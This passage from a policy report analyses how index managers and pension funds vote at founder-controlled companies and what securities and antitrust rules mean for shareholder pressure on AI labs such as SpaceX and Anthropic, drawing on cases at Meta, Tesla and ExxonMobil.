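| Usual support for equal votes | 25% to 28% | 30% to 33% |
| Estimated support outside the founders' shares | 75% to 80% | 70% to 75% |
| Response | Kept its share structure | Kept its share structure |

All three index managers favour one vote per share in principle, and in recent years they have generally voted for proposals to adopt it at both companies. State Street says in its policy that it is necessary for ownership rights. The vote totals are consistent with this record. The three managers own about a fifth of Meta's ordinary shares and probably cast a quarter of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control. If all three had opposed the proposal, support among those votes could hardly have reached 75%.

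So index managers will oppose even the most famous founders when a general policy requires it. A founder with a majority of the votes has no need to punish them or to respond. Meta, then called Facebook, did once give way on voting rights when it dropped a plan for a new class of non-voting shares in 2017, but it did so just before a trial in a shareholder lawsuit. Shareholders had approved the plan the year before with the help of Zuckerberg's votes.

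The managers would probably support a similar proposal at Anthropic but be outvoted. At SpaceX, the ownership and solicitation rules would make it hard to get such a proposal onto the ballot.

### Tesla, where the founder had no majority

Tesla's November 2025 vote on Musk's pay is a better test of deference, because Musk held about 15% of the votes and outside shareholders could have won. The award could give him about another 12% of Tesla, worth close to $1 trillion, if the company met a series of targets over ten years. Musk had said he wanted more voting power before building a large number of AI-controlled robots, so shareholders were deciding on his control as well as his pay.

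More than 75% of the votes cast were in favour, or roughly 70% excluding Musk's own. The two largest voting advisers had recommended rejection. Two universal owners in the strict sense, Norway's sovereign wealth fund and CalPERS (California's main public pension fund), voted no.

The three index managers held about 17% of Tesla, or some 570 million shares. About 600 million votes opposed the award. If all three had voted all their shares against it, only about 30 million of the opposing votes would be left for Norway's fund, CalPERS and the many investors who follow the proxy advisers. So at least one of the three very probably supported the award.

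Tesla's chair had warned that Musk might leave if shareholders rejected the award, and much of the share price depended on investors' faith in him. An index manager that thought losing Musk would cost its clients more than the award had a financial reason to vote for it. The same reasoning could apply to a lab's founders even if they lost their voting majority, and it would be strongest in a safety dispute serious enough for them to threaten to resign.

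At the same meeting, shareholders voted on whether Tesla should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favor and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla's rules counted abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. The vote was only advisory, however, and nearly three months later the board announced a $2 billion investment in xAI.

Index managers don't always agree on pay. In May 2026, 81% of votes went against an $821 million award to the chief executive of Welltower, a property company. BlackRock and State Street opposed it and Vanguard supported it, according to *The Accountability Gap* (Gaster, Falada and Landis Weaver, 2026), an analysis for a group of religious investors that campaigns on such issues. The analysis also found that Vanguard voted on 25 of the pay packages that shareholders rejected in 2026 and supported 17 of them. It covered only rejected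 packages, so it doesn't show how Vanguard votes on pay in general.

### Why average support rose in 2026

Average support for shareholder proposals in the US rose to 27.9% in the 2026 season from 24.3% a year earlier, according to Broadridge's figures in Randall. Over the same period, the number of environmental and social proposals that came to a vote fell by 47%. This change in the mix of proposals could have raised the average even if investors had not become more willing to support them.

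Suppose shareholders vote on 100 governance proposals that each win 35% support, and 100 environmental and social proposals that each win 10%. Average support is 22.5%. The next year, campaigners again file 100 governance proposals but only 53 environmental and social ones, and support for each type stays the same. The average rises to 26.3% because the less popular type makes up a smaller share of the total.

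BlackRock's figures show how much the mix of proposals could matter. Between its last two voting years, the number of US governance proposals rose from 247 to 262, while the number of environmental and social proposals fell from 266 to 182. Median support across the market rose from 20.4% to 23.6% for governance proposals and fell from 10.4% to 6.7% for environmental and social ones. Weighting each median by the number of proposals gives a combined figure of 15.2% in the first year and 16.7% in the second. If only the mix had changed, the second figure would have been 16.3%, so on this rough method the mix accounts for about three-quarters of the rise. An average of medians isn't the same as Broadridge's average, so this calculation illustrates the effect of the mix but doesn't measure its contribution to the 27.9%.

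The remaining proposals may also be stronger, because campaigners are more likely to drop proposals they expect to fail when votes are harder to win. Proposals for companies to disclose their political spending won 42% of the vote on average, a record. This disclosure is simple and many companies already provide it, so these proposals are a useful model for anyone who wants index managers to support a proposal at an AI company.

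EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) compares Broadridge's figures with those of the Conference Board, a business research group, which found a smaller rise in average support, from 23% to 24%. ISS STOXX counted 162 environmental and social proposals, down from 239. Even on Broadridge's measure, average support remained well below the 40.1% of 2021. The falling support for environmental and social proposals is a more relevant guide for an AI safety proposal than the rising average.

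### What voting records leave out

Index managers may achieve more in private than their votes suggest. When a company agrees to a request, shareholders often withdraw their proposal before a vote, so the success doesn't appear in voting records. ISS STOXX thinks private negotiation explains part of the recent fall in proposals. A manager might also vote for a company's directors because the company has already done what the manager wanted.

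Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to tell whether an investor's vote changed a company's behaviour. In March 2025, BlackRock voted against a director of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, because it judged that fewer than half of the board were independent. A year later the company nominated two new independent directors, and BlackRock supported everyone on the ballot. The earlier vote may have prompted the nominations, but South Korea was also tightening its governance rules at the time, and the company may have acted for that reason.

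Vanguard examined the same board in 2025 and at first also thought that it lacked an independent majority. It contacted Hanwha Ocean, which explained that its website was out of date and that five of its nine directors were independent. Two of the world's largest investors thus reached different conclusions about whether most of the directors were independent, which should be easy to check. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a lab's unreleased model was safe.

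Index managers also limit the pressure they apply in private. BlackRock doesn't file proposals, nominate directors, run public campaigns or announce its votes in advance, and it took part in no joint engagement with other investors in 2025. A lab's directors would therefore know that a disagreement with BlackRock was unlikely to become public before a vote or to involve other shareholders.

Vanguard and State Street publish the names of companies they talk to, so outsiders should eventually learn whether the managers have met SpaceX and Anthropic, though perhaps not what they asked for. Votes will be easier to check, because US funds must publish their voting records for the twelve months to June by the end of August. If the two labs hold annual meetings before July 2027, the index funds' votes will be public by that September.

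## Campaigns and the law: when large investors pressed a company, and what followed

In May 2021 the three largest index managers helped a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, replace three of the twelve directors of the oil company ExxonMobil, partly because of how the company was handling climate change. This is the best example for people who hope that index funds will restrain the AI labs, because the managers voted against the board of a very large company over a risk to the whole market and won.

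### What Engine No. 1 asked for

Engine No. 1 announced its formation on 1 December 2020. Within a week it said it would nominate four directors at Exxon, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). The firm had no track record, but Christopher Ailman, who ran investments for California's teachers' pension fund, endorsed the campaign immediately. LexBlog puts Engine No. 1's holding at $50 million in a company worth more than $250 billion, or about 0.02%.

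Exxon was unusually vulnerable. It lost $22 billion in 2020, and its shares had trailed its rivals' for years while its chief executive's stock awards kept growing. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had spent too much on projects that returned too little, that its outside directors knew too little about the energy industry, and that it had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. The fund wanted new directors with energy experience, stricter tests for new spending, a plan for the energy transition, and executive pay that matched these aims. It did not ask Exxon to accept lower profits for the good of shareholders' other investments.

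Exxon's twelve candidates and the fund's four competed for twelve seats. BlackRock voted for three of the fund's candidates and Vanguard for two. State Street also backed some of them (Prentice and Kerber, 2026, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*). The fund's winning candidates were Gregory Goff, who had run a refining company; Kaisa Hietala, who had built up a renewable fuels business; and Alexander Karsner, a former US assistant energy secretary.

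The three managers owned about a fifth of Exxon, so the fund would probably have lost without their votes. The head of Ceres, a nonprofit that had rallied investors behind the campaign, wrote to BlackRock afterwards: "Your votes helped to change the course of history" (quoted in Hunter, 2026, *SEC's Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*).

### What Exxon did next

Replacing a company's directors over its handling of a risk counts as effective stewardship under the definition given at the start. It is less clear that Exxon's new directors made its later decisions more cautious.

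In January 2022 Exxon set a target of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the emissions from burning the fuel it sells. The new directors may have hastened this, but Exxon's rivals Shell and BP had already set net-zero targets for 2050 by the day of the vote, and their own shareholders were pressing them to do more (Fortune, 2021).

Exxon's oil and gas output kept growing, from about 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, partly because it bought Pioneer, a large shale producer, for $60 billion. The company had not invested heavily in renewables as many of its peers had, according to Follow This' *Exxon Mobil’s megadeal to test climate-aware shareholders*, which draws on Reuters. Its share price had by then more than doubled since early 2021, mostly because oil and gas prices recovered.

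If the campaign aimed to make Exxon more profitable, it went well, though mostly because oil prices rose. It did little that outsiders can measure to reduce a market-wide risk. The new directors, like the rest of the board, owed their duties to Exxon, and the financial argument for restraint became much weaker once oil was very profitable again.

Exxon also became harder to press. In 2024 it sued two small investors, one of them Follow This, over a climate proposal. The pension fund CalPERS voted against the whole board in protest, but the directors won about 95% of the vote on average. The three index managers together held a fifth of the shares, so they must have supported nearly all of the directors. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* describes how Exxon began inviting individual shareholders in September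 2025 to sign a standing instruction to vote as its board recommends. Exxon has also sought to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas.

### What the Exxon campaign needed

Engine No. 1 could win because every Exxon share carried one vote and nobody controlled the company. It also paid for a campaign that the index managers would not have started, and it could argue that its proposed changes would make shareholders richer. The table shows how far the two listed labs meet these conditions.

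| Condition | ExxonMobil, 2021 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders can win a vote | Yes | No, Musk has about 84% of the votes | No, the founders have 50.1% and a trust picks most directors |
| An activist has reason to pay for a campaign | Yes, since it could win | Only for publicity | Only for publicity, unless the founders disagree |
| Change promises higher returns | Yes, after years of poor results | Hard to argue for a slower AI business | Hard to argue while the shares are rising |

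Money doesn't fully explain why Engine No. 1 paid for its campaign at Exxon. It budgeted about $30 million and held a $50 million stake, so Exxon's shares would have had to rise 60% for the gain to cover the cost. But winning made the firm famous, and a month later it launched its own index fund. A campaigner worried about AI might likewise accept a loss, and some wealthy people who fear AI could easily afford one. They would still need index managers to vote with them, and would probably have to make a case based on returns to persuade them.

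At Exxon, that case became convincing only after the company had done badly. A lab might become vulnerable after a serious accident or the theft of a model, once shareholders could see what carelessness had cost them. That would be too late if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

Investors who press a company for the sake of returns may also change direction when they see different opportunities. In 2025 Engine No. 1 joined Chevron in a plan to build gas-fired power plants for AI data centres.

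### The pension funds' letter to SpaceX

Large pension funds that vote their own shares are universal owners in the strict sense, and they have a much stronger financial reason to act than index managers do. Suppose a pension fund holds $200 billion in shares. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that halves the market would be worth $100 million to its members. In the earlier illustration, a manager with fifty times as much money would gain only $25 million in fees.

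On 13 May 2026, CalPERS and the officials in charge of New York City's and New York State's pension money wrote to Musk and two other SpaceX executives. The pension investors, who together oversee more than $1 trillion, objected to about half a dozen terms reported in the press. They called the overall arrangement the "most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale, according to *‘It’s crazy’* (Tully, 2026).

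The letter was about shareholders' rights, not AI. The funds objected to Musk's extra votes, his power to block his own removal, the company's exemption from having a mostly independent board, compulsory arbitration, and the limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals.

SpaceX published its registration statement a week later, and Tully found all the disputed terms in it. The company listed on 12 June with Musk's control intact. A week may have been too short to rewrite the terms, but SpaceX also had little reason to try. If SpaceX made up 0.1% of the three funds' investments, their combined stake would normally be about $1 billion, while the offering raised $86 billion. If all three had refused to buy, SpaceX would have lost buyers for a little over 1% of the offering.

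The funds were not yet public shareholders when they wrote. Once SpaceX entered the main indexes in late June, any pension fund that tracked those indexes had to buy the shares or make a deliberate exception. CalPERS manages most of its stock portfolio itself and largely follows an index, so it very probably owns some. If a fund had $200 billion in stocks and 0.1% of that in SpaceX, its $200 million stake would more than meet SpaceX's ownership threshold for proposals. But the fund would own only about 0.01% of the company and would still have to solicit Musk's support.

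If the same officials sent Anthropic a similar letter, it drew far less attention. Anthropic's founders also control the general vote, so the objection about equal votes applies there too. But a pension fund worried about AI risk might not want to weaken the trust by demanding one vote per share. It could instead ask for trustees who know more about AI safety, or ask the trust to publish its reasons when it appoints a director. Such requests would place little burden on Anthropic, and the trustees could agree to them without a shareholder vote.

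### When talking to a company becomes influencing control

An index manager that loses passive investor status at a company must replace the short Schedule 13G with the longer Schedule 13D. It must then disclose its plans and recent trades, and update the filing within days of any important change. That would be a serious burden for a manager with hundreds of funds that trade every day, especially at the many large companies where it owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares.

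In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a stricter view of which investors count as passive. A shareholder could still explain its opinions and how they affected its votes, but it might lose its passive status if it pressed a company to change a policy, for example by making its support for the directors conditional on the change. BlackRock and Vanguard held fewer meetings with companies for a time (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*).

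An index manager may therefore ask a company whether outsiders tested its latest model, and may later vote against a director if the answer is poor. It takes a risk by warning the director beforehand that its vote depends on more testing, although that warning would give the director a reason to act. A published policy that applies to every AI company is probably safer than a demand aimed at one, since managers already publish general policies on board independence and pay.

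In September 2026 the staff eased the position slightly. They said routine engagement did not trigger the 2025 guidance, and an investor would not lose its status merely by joining talks a company had requested about a coming vote. The clarification helps most with meetings that companies want, and a lab that would rather not discuss its safety tests could leave them off the agenda.

### The SEC's report on the Exxon campaign

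On 7 October 2026, more than five years after the Exxon vote, the SEC published the results of an investigation into it. The SEC brought no charges and found no violations. It issued a report of investigation, a tool it rarely uses, to tell investors how it would view similar conduct in future.

The investigation concerned Climate Action 100+, a coalition that investors formed in 2017 to press large polluters. Its members, mostly pension funds and fund managers, agreed to engage with a list of target companies, and the coalition alerted them to votes it considered important. In April 2021 it changed its rules to allow alerts about director elections, and then issued one about the contest at Exxon.

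The legal question was whether the members had become a "group". When investors agree to act together in voting, the law adds up their shares, so three investors with 2% each count as a single owner of 6% and must file a Schedule 13D. As Hunter explains, the agreement doesn't have to be explicit. The SEC said that votes cast after a coalition had singled out an election, along with efforts to sway other members, could be circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Investors who reach the same decision separately are not a group. When BlackRock joined, it said it would decide its own votes, but the SEC's view is that such a statement counts only if the investor behaves accordingly.

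The SEC also warned that a manager could lose its passive status by joining a coalition that targets particular policies at particular companies, even if the members did not form a group. An official told the *Financial Times* that some of those involved "came very close to not being passive" (quoted by Almazora). BlackRock, which had joined in 2020, and State Street pulled back from the coalition in early 2024, while Vanguard had never joined.

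*SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) says the report covers state pension funds as well as the largest managers. According to Almazora, the SEC found that some pension funds in the coalition had pushed the managers to take tougher positions. These clients had a stronger interest than their managers in reducing a market-wide risk, and were trying to make up for the difference. People who expect listings to bring effective stewardship would welcome this pressure, but managers now have a legal reason to keep such clients at a distance.

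The SEC may apply similar reasoning to the firms that advise investors on voting. A presidential order of December 2025 told the SEC to examine whether such a firm can turn its clients into a group, and Hunter notes that the SEC has gone to court to obtain voting data from Institutional Shareholder Services. In January 2026, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, urged them to reconsider their policies, including the common promise to vote all their clients' shares (Daly 2026, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*).

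### Why the 5% line does not yet apply at the labs

By the earlier estimates, all index funds together own a little over 2% of SpaceX's Class A shares and about 2.6% of Anthropic's. They could openly agree on how to vote at either lab and stay under the limit, as long as no large shareholder joined them.

This freedom may last only a year or two, because the rule starts to restrict index managers as their stakes become large enough to be useful. If index funds own between 8% and 15% of SpaceX by the end of 2027, and Vanguard holds a third of those shares, Vanguard would have very roughly 4% to 9% of Class A. It would then matter a good deal whether its two stewardship teams' holdings were counted separately.

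Even now, the managers are unlikely to speak more bluntly to a lab just because the law allows it. Their staff use much the same engagement rules at thousands of companies, and they write those rules for companies where the managers do own more than 5%.

### The coal lawsuit

Antitrust law poses a separate danger, and it has no 5% threshold. In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They allege that the managers used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies cut production and so raise the price of coal. By January 2026, eleven states were pursuing the case.

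American law lets an investor own shares in several competitors if it holds them solely for investment and doesn't use them to reduce competition. It also bans agreements that restrain trade. The states claim that the managers broke both rules, and they don't have to show that anyone intended to harm consumers.

In August 2025 the judge, Jeremy Kernodle, let most of the case proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reported. At that stage a judge assumes the claims are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not mean that the asset managers did anything wrong. But the evidence he thought relevant was quite ordinary. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), it included joining climate groups, making similar public commitments,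 talking to the companies' executives, and voting the same way on disclosure.

Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and to keep its US businesses out of groups with climate-focused investment or stewardship aims, ESG Dive reports. It also accepted what NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) calls "Passivity Commitments", including a promise not to try to change a company's behaviour by threatening to sell its shares. The settlement also requires Vanguard to make reasonable efforts to offer savers a choice of voting policy, according to the Climate Litigation Database. This may help explain why Vanguard is extending that choice to all its US share index funds in 2027.

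The payment was slightly more than the $25 million that the manager in the earlier example would gain from cutting the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 points. Vanguard also had legal costs and gave up some of its freedom to act. Managers who remember this case will probably think hard before they press a whole industry again.

BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. According to the Climate Litigation Database, they asked the judge in March 2026 to rule for them on part of it without a trial, and the states replied in April. By May the two sides were exchanging evidence, and the managers were arguing that the supposed path from their investments to household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (quoted in Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024)). NTD's *Vanguard, World’s 2nd Largest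 Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* gives a target trial date of 2028, so the managers may have to wait years for a clear answer about what the law allows.

Politicians can also punish an asset manager without winning in court. Texas blacklisted BlackRock in 2022 for supposedly boycotting energy companies, and in 2024 a state schools fund withdrew $8.5 billion from it. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that the company has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. Those investments give BlackRock another financial interest in the rapid growth of AI.

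### The rule on shareholder proposals

Index managers rarely start campaigns, but they vote on proposals that other shareholders file. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in the voting papers it sends to all shareholders. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule.

By 1 December the rule was still in force. McRitchie (2026), a long-standing shareholder campaigner who opposes the plan, writes in *Lobby Day* that the public comment period closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before most companies hold their 2027 annual meetings. In October the SEC had only two members, both Republicans, so the proposal will probably pass if both still support it. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026, *SEC shareholder proposal changes*) that opponents could then sue and that a court might suspend the change.

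The case for abolishing Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals, is partly legal. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that Congress never gave the SEC power to decide which questions shareholders may vote on, and that the decision belongs to the state where a company is incorporated. He says shareholder proposals would not disappear, since states and companies could set their own terms. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that the federal rule has kept states from developing their own law.

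Supporters of the plan also think that campaigners misuse the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the plan, saying that "special interests" had used the rule to advance their own agendas at other shareholders' expense (*U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC's Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Rulemaking* (2026)). The SEC estimates that the plan would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 for each proposal.

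Opponents reply that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares gained 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $130 million, compared with a cost of $49,000. But most proposals fail, and the research concerned governance, so it is weak evidence of the value of a proposal on AI safety. Ceres makes the more relevant argument that the rule leads companies to talk to their investors. Attanayake (2026) points out in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that a company can feel pressure to take even a non-binding proposal seriously.

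Investors also fear a "race to the bottom", in which states such as Delaware and Texas compete for companies by restricting shareholders, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Atkins welcomes competition between states as a source of better rules. Texas's treatment of SpaceX's shareholders suggests that the investors have good reason to worry, because company executives choose where to incorporate.

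The plan would also let a company's managers use the votes that shareholders entrust to them against a proposal that isn't on the company's own ballot. Shareholders could prevent this by ticking a box, but many small investors would presumably not notice it, so a campaigner who sent out separate voting papers would find it harder to win.

Abolishing the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals would have a limited effect at the labs at first. To submit a proposal under the present rule, a shareholder must have owned at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. An investor who bought Anthropic shares when it listed can't qualify until November 2027, in time for the 2028 annual meeting. SpaceX's own conditions are already much stricter than the federal ones. If the SEC abolishes the rule, Delaware law and Anthropic's bylaws will determine whether the company has to print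 proposals.

A shareholder proposal at Anthropic would fail if the founders opposed it, but the vote count would show what the other shareholders wanted, as it does at Meta. Without proposals, an index manager unhappy about safety could still vote against directors. However, outsiders couldn't tell whether its complaint was about safety, pay or something else, and the 2025 guidance makes it risky for the manager to state its demands beforehand.

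### Pressing several labs at once

A restraint on every lab would help universal owners most, but antitrust law makes it the riskiest thing they could ask for. An agreement among competing labs to release models later or train fewer of them would reduce supply, which is close to what the states accuse the managers of doing with coal.

The managers would also struggle to convince a court that safety was their real motive for asking rival labs to hold back, because index funds stand to gain from the higher prices that weaker competition could bring. Proving that the danger was real might not help either. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the US Supreme Court rejected that defence.

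The table compares several actions index managers could take. The ratings are rough judgments, and the passive-status ratings assume that a manager owns more than 5% of the lab.

| Action | Risk to passive investor status | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at each lab under their own policy | Low | Low |
| Discuss security or outside testing with one lab | Low if they make no threats | Low |
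| Tell one lab to delay a model or lose their votes | High | Low to moderate |
| Join a coalition that asks several labs to slow down | High | High |
| Lobby for a law that slows every lab | Low | Low, since the law largely protects lobbying |

Managers could reduce the antitrust risk by asking each lab separately for measures that don't limit what it sells, such as better protection against theft. Rivals can't exploit these measures, so they would help even without an agreement between labs. But some risk would remain, because Kernodle counted similar commitments and matching votes on disclosure as relevant evidence against the managers.

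Coal may also be a poor guide to AI. No court has yet ruled on shareholders who press AI labs to be careful, and the managers could still win the Texas case. Delaying a release by a few months for safety tests might not raise prices, whereas cutting coal production can. If the government asked the labs to slow down, or Congress exempted safety agreements from antitrust law, investors could support a joint limit with much less fear of an antitrust suit.

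Until then, the law discourages investors from making the request that would matter most at Anthropic, which says it will slow down only if its rivals do. Investors who wanted Anthropic to slow down would have to help get its rivals to slow down too. The safest way to do that is to lobby for a law, which requires no votes at the labs and was possible before any lab listed.
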